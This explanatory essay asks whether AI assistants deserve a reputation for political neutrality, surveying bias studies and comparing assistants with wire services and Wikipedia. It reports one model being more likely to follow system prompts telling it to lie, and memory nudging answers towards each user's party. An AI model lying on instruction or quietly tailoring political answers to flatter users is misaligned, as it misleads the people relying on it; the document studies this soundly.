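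Developers decided how their assistants search and what the assistants tell users about the results, though they didn't choose these sources one by one. They can stop an assistant from citing a site on the day a reporter exposes it, whereas nobody can recall a model that a campaign has already downloaded. They also have a strong commercial reason to act, since their own product gives the slanted answer.

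## Whether assistants deserve the reputation

If assistants are slanted, a fall in trust corrects a mistake and destroys nothing of value. Answering this objection requires evidence about how assistants behave, to test premise 5, that the belief in their neutrality is accurate enough to be worth keeping. The evidence supports different conclusions depending on how "neutral" is defined.

### Equal treatment, equal approval and fidelity to evidence

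An assistant could be neutral by treating each side's arguments with the same care, by giving answers that both sides approve of equally, or by stating what the evidence supports, whichever side that helps. An assistant that meets one of these standards often meets the others, but not always.

The evidence supports a plain no to the question of whether fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. An assistant that gave each side an equally long and sympathetic paragraph would mislead people. But a plain no would annoy many Republicans, so a vaguer answer about how many people doubt the result might get more equal approval from both sides. Stray and colleagues expect that seeking such approval would usually push assistants towards accuracy, because readers object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they haven't tested this.

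Assistants can take equal treatment too far. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed that particular fault. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, cites the case in his essay *AI's Political Architecture* and argues that assistants need to recognize when a question has an answer.

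Evidence can't settle a moral question such as whether abortion should be legal. It can show how many abortions take place and at what stage, but not whether a fetus has a right to life. An assistant that treats both sides equally might give each a paragraph. But in the study by Stray and colleagues, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for such an answer than for one that argued their own side. The researchers attribute the drop to people disliking that the answer included the other side. An assistant could win back that approval only by saying less for legal abortion, which would treat the sides unequally.

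### Short answers to open questions

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), The Washington Post tested whether chatbots give both sides when nobody asks them to. The newspaper put more than two dozen political questions to the models behind the main chatbots and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both.

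OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. It endorsed abolishing the electoral college and adopting single-payer health care. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57% and only the left-leaning side in 43%. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave even more left-leaning ones. Even Arya, which Gab says it built with conservative principles, made left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

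OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that people don't normally use Claude this way. The Post used the developer interface, so the models lacked the instructions that companies give their own consumer products. The thirty-word limit also left little room for a second argument, but Gemini included one nearly every time, so the limit doesn't fully explain the other models' results.

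Gemini earned part of its high score by giving arguments for and against using the US military to conquer territory for resources. No other model offered a case for conquest. The Post's method counts Gemini's answer as balanced, though many people would call it a failure of judgment. The method also doesn't check whether the arguments are accurate.

### What Americans see in the answers

A reporter's idea of a left-leaning argument may differ from the public's. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall, whose questions the Post borrowed, had 24 models from eight companies answer 30 political questions, then showed Americans anonymous pairs of answers and asked which way the answers leaned. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people.

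On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that respondents perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they couldn't distinguish from neutral on average.

Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant in the answers, though Democrats saw a smaller one. Their agreement is good evidence that the slant was real, at least on these questions, most of which depend on values. People with strong views tend to think that balanced coverage is biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. This effect could lead Republicans to see a left-wing slant in a fair answer, but it should lead Democrats to see a right-wing one.

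The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance. People then saw less slant, particularly Republicans, and were more willing to use the models. Asked whether to keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had argued for abolition without mentioning deterrence or victims' families, while a Google model with the neutral instruction gave strong arguments for both sides. So a model can often give a more balanced answer than the one it gives by default. But the neutral answers also used more words like "complex" and "careful", and Hall warns that such hedging can favour the status quo. On a factual question, hedging could hide the answer.

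The ranking of the models is less reliable than the overall lean. DeepSeek's models seemed about neutral in this survey, but the Post found one nearly as one-sided as OpenAI's. When Hall and his colleagues repeated their survey in late summer 2025, Grok seemed the most left-wing of the major models.

Stray and colleagues collected approval scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, that give an idea of how large the lean is. They tested models current in early 2026, and also had GPT write answers arguing for one side and balanced answers with a short paragraph for each side.

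| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Liberals' approval of the openly liberal answers was 0.28 higher than conservatives', which gives a benchmark for partisan answers. The gap was 0.12 for GPT's default answers and 0.06 for Claude's. By this measure, the default answers leaned left but were closer to balanced than to partisan. They leaned right on a few issues, including school vouchers, where conservatives approved of most models' answers more than liberals did.

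Grok's near-equal scores are weaker evidence of evenhandedness than they appear, because an average difference near zero is possible even when most of the individual answers are slanted. Its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation, and these differences roughly cancelled out. On 19 of the 20 issues, another answer got more approval from one side and at least as much from the other.

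### How the companies test their own models

Anthropic's results look much better. Its test contains 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and the prompts in each pair come from opposing political perspectives. One might ask for a persuasive essay for a policy and the other for an essay against it. A Claude model judges whether the two answers are comparable in depth and quality. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 passed 98.3% of pairs without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for its predecessor. Most of the improvement came from requests for persuasion and for humorous stories with a political point. The model also refused 2.1% of the prompts, down from 5.1%.

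In October 2026 Anthropic announced an even-handedness score of 99% for three newer models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from an automated news site, points out that the announcement didn't give the number of prompt pairs or identify the grader. The site ran its own 36 pairs through two of the models, using a judge from another company, and the models passed between 34 and 36. That is encouraging, but with so few pairs even a perfect score is compatible with a true pass rate of about 90%.

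These scores are compatible with the Post's finding that Claude often gave only the left-leaning side. Anthropic's test mainly measures whether Claude helps a conservative as well as it helps a liberal, while the Post tested what a model tells someone who hasn't taken a side. An assistant could write excellent essays for and against the death penalty on request and still argue for abolition whenever someone asks an open question about it.

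Anthropic also measures how often an answer acknowledges opposing views, and those scores have been much lower. eWeek's *Anthropic* reports that in the company's 2025 test, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46% of answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%, although both scored about 95% for evenhandedness. Anthropic later described Opus 4.8, the model the Post tested, as substantially better at this than the version before it. The ideal score is probably below 100%, because an essay written to argue one side doesn't always need to mention the other.

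Anthropic's 2025 comparison also covered competitors' models, and Fortune lists their evenhandedness scores as 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, its grades differed most from the original grader's for Llama 4, the model with the lowest score.

OpenAI's evaluation distinguishes five kinds of political bias and also uses the company's own model as the grader. Hall objects that a model may not detect a slant it shares, and that the public is unlikely to trust companies that grade themselves. He and his colleagues found that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left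 content and 2.0% of far-right content. Such errors matter less when a grader compares two answers than when it places one on a political scale, but they are a good reason to check the results against human ratings.

OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT can give biased answers, but linked them to emotionally charged prompts, especially left-leaning ones. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, replied that neutral questions had also produced biased answers. For example, it asked ChatGPT to say in one word whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for the 2025 government shutdown. That question is calmly worded but leaves no room for a balanced answer, so the response is weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves by default. The Post's questions challenge OpenAI's account better because models could present both sides, and Gemini usually did.

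### Recommending a party

Explaining two sides of an issue is easier than choosing fairly among a dozen parties. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* describes a test of the harder task, run in February and March 2026 by a team under the computer scientist Stephanie Brandl. The team showed several models Danish politicians' answers to a voting-advice questionnaire, described them as the views of fictitious voters, and asked which party each voter should choose.

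The models recommended three parties far too often: the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and the free-market Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never made the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats their first choice. When the models answered political questionnaires themselves, their answers placed them at the centre or left of it. A simple left-wing bias would explain those answers, but not why the models recommended the Liberal Alliance so often.

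A lack of information may be part of the explanation. The researchers gave the models no background material, and most models are trained mainly on English-language sources. A product that searched the web for the parties' programmes might do better. But a party loses a recommendation whether the model is biased against it or has little information about it, and the voter can't tell which.

### ChatGPT with and without memory

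All these tests assume that an assistant gives roughly the same answer to everyone who asks the same question. But ChatGPT can remember a user's earlier conversations, and researchers at Princeton University tested whether that changes what it tells people about politics. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives their preliminary results.

From October 31 to November 3, 2026, the team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions through each participant's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and voting advice. One question was whom to vote for in Texas, given that the user cared most about the cost of living.

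Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory. ChatGPT's answers vary each time, so the team compared the gap between answers with and without memory to the gap between two answers given under the same setting. Memory widened the gap by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

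The answers also moved towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. If memory affected Democrats and Republicans equally, the answers they received would be about 0.2 standard deviations further apart, a small difference of about a sixth of a point. The shift came mostly from what the answers emphasised, since the sources and tone barely changed.

A few answers changed much more. For a Michigan Democrat who said protecting democracy mattered most, the answer was rated 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on, when it recommended the Democratic candidate. For an Ohio Republican who cared most about drug prices, the rating was −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on, so memory removed a slant towards the Democrats.

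ChatGPT almost never endorsed a candidate outright. The judges found only 2 endorsements in 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on.

The design avoids several weaknesses of earlier tests. It used real accounts, and a judge that rates everything as slightly too left-leaning would make the same error with memory on and off, so the error would mostly cancel out. But people who let researchers install a browser extension may not be typical users. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location, so the comparison may miss some effects of personalisation.

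### How a less evenhanded assistant can seem more neutral

An assistant could seem fairer if it slanted its answers slightly towards each user. Because of the hostile media effect, Democrats and Republicans may each see an answer as neutral only if it leans slightly towards their own party.

Suppose that on the Princeton scale an answer seems neutral to a Democrat at −0.5 and to a Republican at +0.5. If an assistant gives both an answer at 0, each thinks it leans half a point toward the other party. If it gives the Democrat an answer at −0.5 and the Republican one at +0.5, both think it is neutral. The assistant now seems more neutral, but it answers the same question differently depending on who asks. Neither user would notice unless they compared answers.

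Stray and colleagues found that participants were only about 2% more likely to call an answer fair when it argued their own side than when it was balanced. Asking users whether their assistant is fair will therefore not reveal whether it flatters them. Testing whether both sides approve equally works only if both sides rate the same text.

Democrats, Republicans and independents in Hall's survey all gave higher quality ratings to answers they judged to have no slant. This seems to point the other way, but some of those answers may have leaned slightly towards the raters' own views.

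OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company would make ChatGPT's default as neutral as possible, but that the solution was to let users personalise it, since people disagree about what "neutral" means. Personalisation is reasonable when a user knowingly asks for a conservative or liberal perspective. It is harder to defend when ChatGPT's memory feature changes the emphasis of an answer without the user asking, because the user may assume that everyone gets the same answer.

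### How much trust the evidence supports

Users can reasonably trust a major assistant not to campaign for a candidate, and Claude, at least, to help with either side's arguments when asked. But a short answer to an open question may not include the best conservative argument. There is least evidence on whether assistants stick to the facts when the facts favour one party, because the largest studies of slant deliberately chose questions about values.

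Recommendations deserve the least trust, and people seem to want them most where they are hardest to check. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations, or about 25 at most in a sample of 250,000. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures than on better-known contests. Assistants can find the least independent information about these lesser-known contests.

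Trust in a familiar assistant shouldn't extend to every product that runs on the same model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts telling it to lie, if it judged the harm to be low.

None of this means that people should ignore assistants. The voter in the earlier example thinks there is a 50% chance that a housing plan would lower rents. Suppose her assistant leans towards the candidate's party, so it says yes to 90% of the plans that would work but also to 40% of those that wouldn't. The table compares what she would believe if she thought the assistant was neutral and right 80% of the time, if she knew about its lean, and if she ignored it.

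| What she thinks of the assistant | Belief in the plan after a yes | Belief in the plan after a no |
|---|---|---|
| It is neutral | 80% | 20% |
| It leans, by as much as it really does | 69% | 14% |
| It is worthless | 50% | 50% |

The objection is right about the drop from 80% to 69%. The voter trusted the assistant too much, and a newspaper that exposed the lean would help her. But if the scandal makes her dismiss the assistant, she ends up at 50%, which is further from the right answer than 80% was. After a no, she would be off by 36 points instead of 6.

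Premise 5 is false if the belief is that assistants are neutral. It is much more plausible if the belief is that the major assistants mostly try to be fair, lean somewhat left by default and are still worth consulting. A ChatGPT scandal that made people distrust Gemini just as much would damage this more accurate belief, since Gemini gave both sides in nearly all its answers to the Post.

Trust in an assistant's neutrality is worth protecting when it depends on how fairly the assistant behaves, because people can then rely on it and companies gain by earning it. If people would keep believing an assistant was neutral whatever it told them, its owner would have no reason to keep it fair, and those people would be better off without the belief.

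## What wire services and Wikipedia show about keeping a name for neutrality

Wire services and Wikipedia have both had to protect a reputation for fairness while partisans used their material. Wire services, which send the same news reports to many newspapers, restrict who may use their text. Wikipedia, which is written by volunteers, lets anyone copy its text and restricts only the use of its name. Neither approach has always kept the material neutral.

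### One report for newspapers of every party

The Associated Press (AP) began in 1846 to share costs. New America's *A Different Kind of AP History* (2015) describes how Moses Yale Beach, publisher of the New York Sun, sped up news of the war with Mexico. The news crossed the Gulf of Mexico by boat, a hired rider carried it through Alabama in a race against the mail, and a mail coach took it to the nearest telegraph office, in Richmond, Virginia. Beach offered rival New York papers an equal share in the venture, and four accepted. AP is still a not-for-profit cooperative.

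In 1850, 95% of American daily and weekly newspapers claimed loyalty to a party, according to an estimate that Hirano and Snyder quote in *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980* (2024). A report written to please one party's papers would have been hard to sell to the other's.

AP's Washington agent, Lawrence Gobright, told a congressional committee in 1862 that his instructions did not let him comment on the facts because his dispatches went to "papers of all manner of politics", whose editors could add their own comments. Smithsonian Magazine's *Associated Press Turns 175 Years Old* quotes a similar remark, dated 1856, in which Gobright called his dispatches "merely dry matters of fact and detail".

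Wire reports were also dry because telegrams were expensive. Melville Stone, who managed AP in the early twentieth century, recalled in *The Associated Press* (reposted in 2014) that the expense once forced reporters to write as briefly as possible. Most of them were telegraph operators with no literary training. But a short report can still be slanted, for instance by mentioning one party's rally and leaving out the other's.

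Stone also thought that bias was riskier for AP than for a single newspaper. A newspaper's bias could pass unchallenged, but any lapse in AP's copy "was certain to be discovered". This makes sense if editors of both parties received the same copy and had a reason to look for faults, though they could still miss a prejudice that both parties shared.

Such scrutiny continued long after most papers had given up their party ties. During the civil rights era, Northern and Southern publishers demanded that AP retract or correct its stories, and AP's editors answered each letter. Complaints from both sides show that people who disagreed were checking the same text, but don't prove that the stories were fair.

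### Whether the telegraph made newspapers neutral

Some historians have argued that neutral wire copy made newspapers themselves less partisan. The best-known evidence comes from Shaw's *News Bias and the Telegraph* (1967). Shaw examined 1,097 stories about presidential campaigns that Wisconsin dailies ran in the Octobers of election years between 1852 and 1916. He counted a story as biased if its value judgments left a modern reader with a good or bad impression of a candidate.

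Between the 1880 and 1884 elections, wire stories rose from 47.4% to 88.5% of the total, and biased stories fell from 42.1% to 3.3%. Over the whole period, wire stories were much less biased than other stories.

| Elections | Wire stories judged biased | Other stories judged biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1852–1880 | 23.2% of 56 | 53.0% of 264 |
| 1884–1916 | 1.4% of 653 | 34.7% of 124 |

The switch to wire copy accounts for roughly half of the fall in bias. About 48% of all stories were biased in the earlier elections and about 7% in the later ones. If newspapers had printed more wire copy but each type of story had stayed as biased as before, the share would have fallen only to about 28%. The other half of the fall came from both types of story becoming less biased, perhaps because local reporters imitated the wire's style, as Shaw suggested.

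Shaw's coders looked for signs that a newspaper had slanted the wire copy it received, such as an opinionated opening paragraph. He didn't test whether AP's own reports were neutral. He had the impression that nearly all the wire stories that papers printed unchanged were unbiased, but he said he did not measure this.

Schudson (2001), in *The objectivity norm in American journalism*, doubts that the telegraph explains much of the drop in newspaper bias. Wire stories rose from none in 1852 to nearly half of all stories in 1880 without any fall in bias, and bias rose again between 1888 and 1892. The 1884 election was also unusual because the candidates' personal integrity mattered more than party loyalty, and many leading Republican papers abandoned their party's nominee, James G. Blaine. Most partisan papers in places like Wisconsin were Republican, so Blaine's candidacy may explain the sudden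 drop in bias better than the telegraph does.

Schudson also rejects the idea that newspapers became neutral because it paid better. Daily readership grew from 3.5 million to 33 million between 1880 and 1920, which allowed many kinds of newspaper to make money. The fiercely partisan papers of William Randolph Hearst and Joseph Pulitzer were among those with the highest circulation.

He mainly argues that printing neutral copy is different from believing one ought to. He dates that belief to the 1920s, when reporters had come to see themselves as a profession and wanted to distinguish themselves from press agents. At its first convention, the American Society of Newspaper Editors adopted a code requiring news reports to be free from opinion or bias.

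Schudson's point about the years before 1880 is a serious problem for Shaw, but the table suggests a partial answer. In those years, newspapers slanted nearly a quarter of the wire stories they printed, and afterwards hardly any. Neutral copy could make a paper less biased only if its editors left the copy alone, and the telegraph doesn't explain why they became willing to do so. The earlier figure is also uncertain because it covers only 56 stories.

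Hirano and Snyder's larger study makes a sudden change in the 1880s look less important. They measured how much space 414 long-lived newspapers gave to each party's people and events from 1880 to 1980. Partisanship fell gradually, and by nearly as much after 1920 as before. They couldn't test the effect of wire copy, because automated searches don't reliably identify it and some papers printed it without credit.

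Hirano and Snyder also found some evidence that differences in tone faded earlier than differences in how much space papers gave each party, as one would expect if editors printed neutral reports but chose which ones to run. Schudson notes that even in the 1890s a typical Republican paper often left Democratic candidates out of its election news. Such a paper could print AP reports word for word and still mislead its readers by leaving out the ones about Democrats.

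This dispute is about why newspapers changed, so it doesn't undermine Gobright's explanation of AP's own motives. AP needed copy that papers of both parties would pay for, even if those papers later became less partisan for other reasons.

### Who could use AP's news

By 1918 AP served about 950 daily newspapers and spent about $3.5 million a year. Its by-laws let each member publish AP news only in a particular newspaper, language and place. Members could not pass the news to outsiders before publishing it, and they had to supply their local news to AP and nobody else.

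International News Service (INS), a rival agency that Hearst owned, was taking AP's news without paying for it. It copied reports from bulletin boards and early editions of newspapers in the East and telegraphed them to its customers in the West, who could sometimes publish before AP's own members. AP sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court.

In *Internat'l News Serv. v. Asso. Press*, the Supreme Court majority held that nobody owns the news as against the public, but that it is "quasi property" between competing agencies. INS therefore couldn't sell AP's news while it was still fresh. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reached a similar result for a different reason. He thought INS was misleading people by implying that it had gathered the news itself, and he would have let it use the news immediately if it credited AP.

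Holmes's argument is closer to the problem of neutrality because it concerns what readers believe about a source. But INS wanted AP's facts without its name, whereas a partisan usually wants the name's credibility. The majority called INS's failure to credit AP significant but did not base its decision on that failure. The ruling protected the money AP had spent on gathering news, and a member would not have violated the ruling by slanting its AP stories.

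The by-laws the Court described limited where members could print AP's news, but not what they could add to it. Shaw's coders found that newspapers added comments in a different typeface, between quoted passages, or in new opening and closing paragraphs. These habits often made it possible to tell AP's words from the newspaper's.

A credit line also helps, because it shows readers that AP is responsible for one story and, by implication, that the newspaper is responsible for the rest. But it may also make a partisan paper look more reliable, since readers see AP's name beside the paper's own stories. In the nineteenth century, readers often didn't know which stories came from AP.

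AP still uses the law to control its material. The *Associated Press Terms of Use* that Denver7 displays forbid visitors, including software that crawls or copies websites, from republishing or rewriting its stories. AP also relied on the 1918 decision when it sued All Headline News for rewriting its stories and posting them without credit. *AP settles lawsuit against Web site that repackaged "hot news"*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reports that All Headline News admitted many instances of improper use.

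Controlling the text can also limit legitimate criticism. The Nation's *Free Association* objected to AP's licence for quoting excerpts, which required a fee and prohibited derogatory use. Someone who wanted to show that an AP story was biased would need to quote it, so a rule meant to protect AP's reputation could also have prevented people from checking whether AP deserved it.

AP protects its name by restricting its staff too. Its statement of values, which Poynter's *Romenesko Memos* reproduces, rejects bias and distortion and promises to identify sources wherever possible. In May 2021 AP reminded employees not to express political opinions in public because doing so could damage its reputation for objectivity. Liberties' *The War on Objectivity in American Journalism* describes how Emily Wilder, a 22-year-old who had just joined AP, broke this rule by posting about Israel and Hamas.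 AP dismissed her, although she wasn't assigned to cover the Middle East. The rule protects perceived neutrality and is only indirectly connected to whether the stories are fair.

### The election of 1876

The most serious charge against AP's early neutrality concerns the presidential election of 1876. Both parties claimed victory in several states, and a commission that Congress set up gave the presidency to the Republican, Rutherford B. Hayes, over the Democrat, Samuel Tilden. According to Blevins's summary, Menahem Blondheim's 1994 history *News Over the Wires* accuses AP of extremely biased coverage in favour of Hayes behind a "veneer of objectivity". William Henry Smith, a leading figure in the organisation, was a close friend of Hayes.

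By Stone's reasoning, AP's Democratic customers should have prevented this. Some opponents noticed and mocked the agency as the "Hayesociated Press". But the customers couldn't easily switch to another agency, because AP had an alliance with Western Union, which carried about 90% of American telegrams by the late 1860s, according to a congressional report that Shaw cites. Selling to both parties restrains an agency only if dissatisfied customers can leave or have a say in running it.

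Blondheim also argues that AP deliberately stayed out of public view, which hid how much control it had over the news. A reader in 1876 might have believed a slanted report, or blamed the local newspaper for it, without thinking about AP.

Blevins doesn't count how many dispatches were slanted, so his summary can't show how far AP departed from neutrality. If Blondheim is right, though, AP kept its reputation for neutrality through a period when it didn't deserve it.

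### Reuters and the danger of a single owner

Reuters, the London news agency, had a different weakness. An agency controlled by one government or wealthy owner may favour whoever controls it, even if its customers disagree with one another. In 1941, the newspaper associations that owned Reuters agreed on rules to prevent this. Thomson Reuters' *The Trust Principles* sets them out. Under the first, Reuters must never "pass into the hands of any one interest, group, or faction". Others require it to remain independent and free from bias, and to supply unbiased and reliable news.

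When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it created a separate company to enforce the principles. This company holds a "Founders Share", which gives it extra votes if someone tries to take control of Thomson Reuters, and nobody may sell the news business without its consent. It must have 14 to 18 directors, known as trustees. Two members of the committee that selects them are chosen after consultation with the European Court of Human Rights and press associations.

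The arrangement still exists, and Thomson Reuters (2026) announced a new chairman in January. But *Principles and power*, a column in The Baron, a website for current and former Reuters staff, asked whether the trustees could really block a takeover. They have substantial powers on paper, but the Thomson family's holding company has owned a majority of the shares since Thomson bought Reuters in 2008. The trustees accepted this after the family promised to support the principles.

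The trustees also don't judge individual stories. Their chairman at the time, Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, said in The Baron's *The Reuter Society* (2014) that they were not a committee for ruling on complaints. The structure makes it harder for an owner to take over the newsroom, but a reader who thinks a story is biased has to complain to Reuters itself.

The principles didn't prevent every hidden interest, either. In 2020 Reuters reported that, according to declassified files, the British government had secretly helped fund the agency's expansion in the Middle East and Latin America in the 1960s and 1970s. The money came through the BBC, so it looked like an ordinary customer's payment. The files didn't establish that the government had changed any stories, but readers couldn't take the secret funding into account.

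### How Wikipedia defines neutrality

Wikipedia needed a neutrality rule because people who disagreed had to write the same article. Without some rule of this kind, each side would keep deleting the other's work. Jimmy Wales, one of its founders, described a neutral text as one that both supporters and opponents of an idea could accept.

The resulting policy, called the neutral point of view, requires articles to represent all the significant views published in reliable sources, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. Editors should describe disputes without taking sides, so an article on abortion should explain who holds which position and why, but not say which is right. Editors should also state undisputed facts plainly, and they don't have to give a fringe theory as much space as the mainstream view.

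This is closer to OpenAI's rule of proportional attention than to Anthropic's rule of equal depth. It also means that an article can be only as balanced as the sources that editors consider reliable. Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other founder, has argued since leaving the project that it has abandoned neutrality and favours left-wing positions. Editors can answer that they exclude some outlets for being inaccurate, not for being conservative. The disagreement is then about whether editors judge left-wing and right-wing outlets by the same standard.

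Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared Wikipedia with Encyclopaedia Britannica, which pays experts to write its articles. They matched 3,918 pairs of articles on US politics and counted phrases that one party's members of Congress used more than the other's. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats and were more slanted overall. But they were also longer, and the slant per word was about the same.

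The gap between the two encyclopedias was smaller for articles that Wikipedia's editors had revised more often. This fits the idea that people who disagree correct one another, though heavily revised articles also differ in other ways, such as how many people read them. Counting phrases is also a crude method. An article may use a party's favourite phrase because the phrase names its subject, and an article with no partisan phrases can still leave out an important argument.

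### Text that anyone may copy

Unlike AP, which goes to court to protect its content, Wikipedia lets anyone copy, change and even sell its articles under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence. The copier must credit the source, indicate any changes, and release the new version under the same licence. On those terms, a political party could legally copy and rewrite every article about its opponents.

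A partisan can copy Wikipedia's text but has to publish it under another name. The text licence doesn't cover the name and logo, which are trademarks of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site. Trademark law is much less useful against someone who imitates only the look of a neutral source, as lookalike local news sites do.

Andrew Schlafly, an American lawyer and teacher, started Conservapedia in 2006 because he thought Wikipedia was biased against conservatives and Christians. The site used similar software but not Wikipedia's text or name, and contributors were told to write their own articles. Its name makes its politics clear, so few readers would have mistaken it for a neutral encyclopedia or blamed Wikipedia for its contents.

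Grokipedia, which xAI launched in October 2025, reused text from Wikipedia. Elon Musk presented it as a less biased alternative, and xAI's model Grok produced more than 800,000 articles for it. Some carried a notice that xAI had adapted the content from Wikipedia. The Verge reported at the time that the PlayStation 5 article, for example, was almost identical to Wikipedia's.

The licence allows this, whatever xAI's aims are. Readers can see from the notice where an article came from, but not which sentences Grok changed. This matters far more in an article about a politician than in one about a games console. Accurate articles on uncontroversial subjects could also lead readers to trust the political ones, even if Grok wrote those quite differently. Grokipedia would then benefit from the work of Wikipedia's volunteers without using Wikipedia's name.

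It is less clear that this harms Wikipedia. A reader who finds a slanted article on Grokipedia knows which company to blame. Some readers might instead conclude that all encyclopedias are politically slanted, but there seems to be no study of whether Grokipedia has had this effect.

### Hidden editors

Someone who secretly edits Wikipedia gets an advantage that Conservapedia and Grokipedia lack, because the text appears under Wikipedia's name. In 2006 the Lowell Sun, a Massachusetts newspaper, reported that staff of the Democratic congressman Marty Meehan had replaced the Wikipedia article about him with a biography from his office. The new version left out his broken promise to limit his time in Congress. Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of its articles, so anyone could compare the two.

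Businesses have done the same on a larger scale. In 2013 Wikipedia's volunteers linked hundreds of accounts to Wiki-PR, a company that edited articles for paying clients. The Wikimedia Foundation demanded that the company stop, and in 2014 changed the site's terms to require paid editors to disclose their employer and client. In 2015 volunteers blocked 381 accounts in another scheme, whose operators had charged people to publish articles and then to protect those articles.

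The disclosure rule is hard to enforce because Wikipedia lets people edit under pseudonyms, so a consultant who wants to hide a client can open a new account. The edit history helps volunteers find suspicious patterns, such as several new accounts praising the same company, but it doesn't show who paid for a change. We also can't tell from the known cases how common paid editing is, since the most careful paid editors are the least likely to get caught.

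### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

The volunteers on each language edition of Wikipedia elect their own administrators, who can block users and delete pages. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation published an assessment which concluded that a group of like-minded administrators had effectively controlled the Croatian edition from 2011 to 2020. The group used its powers against editors who disagreed and slanted articles towards Croatian nationalism. Some articles played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War.

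The Croatian edition had the same neutrality policy as the others, and its edit history was also public, but the people in charge of applying the policy were breaking it. Croatian speakers can read Serbian and Bosnian without much difficulty, yet each language has its own edition, which left the Croatian one with fewer editors who saw the war differently. More revisions make an article fairer only if people with different views are free to make them.

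In 2013 Croatian newspapers reported on the edition's slant, and the education minister, Željko Jovanović, warned students that much of its content was dubious or false. The public record made the problem easy to document. But the Foundation generally leaves content to volunteers, and the volunteers who objected couldn't outvote or overrule the administrators for another seven years.

Jovanović told students to use more reliable sources, including Wikipedia in English and other major languages. He judged the editions separately even though they share a name, which is slight evidence that a scandal in one doesn't necessarily spread to the others. Students who followed his advice could check the English article for themselves, which gave them a reason to keep trusting it that didn't depend on the name.

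### How assistants compare

The table compares wire services and Wikipedia with AI assistants.

| | Wire services | Wikipedia | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of content | The agency writes the copy. Newspapers choose what to print and may add to it. | Volunteers write the articles under common rules. Anyone may copy and change them elsewhere. | The developer trains the model. Deployers can change its instructions and sources, and sometimes its training. |
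| Control of the name | The agency owns its name and uses contracts and credit lines to control its use. | The Wikimedia Foundation owns the name, separately from the text. | Each company owns its brand, but nobody owns the belief that assistants are neutral. |
| Public record of changes | Different newspapers' versions can be compared, but the agency's drafts are private. | Readers can see nearly every edit, its date and the account that made it. | Some developers publish system prompts and rules, but most deployers don't. Answers are usually private. |
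| Correction of errors | The agency sends a correction to all its customers, who can print it. | Anyone can correct most articles, but copies elsewhere may keep the error. | The developer can change future answers, but rarely tells people who received a wrong one. |

AI assistants differ most from wire services and Wikipedia in what outsiders can inspect. Democratic and Republican editors could read the same AP dispatch, and anyone who doubts a Wikipedia article can look at its earlier versions. An assistant writes a new answer each time, usually in private, and the answer can vary with the user. Someone who doubts an answer therefore can't check it by having a neighbour ask the same question.

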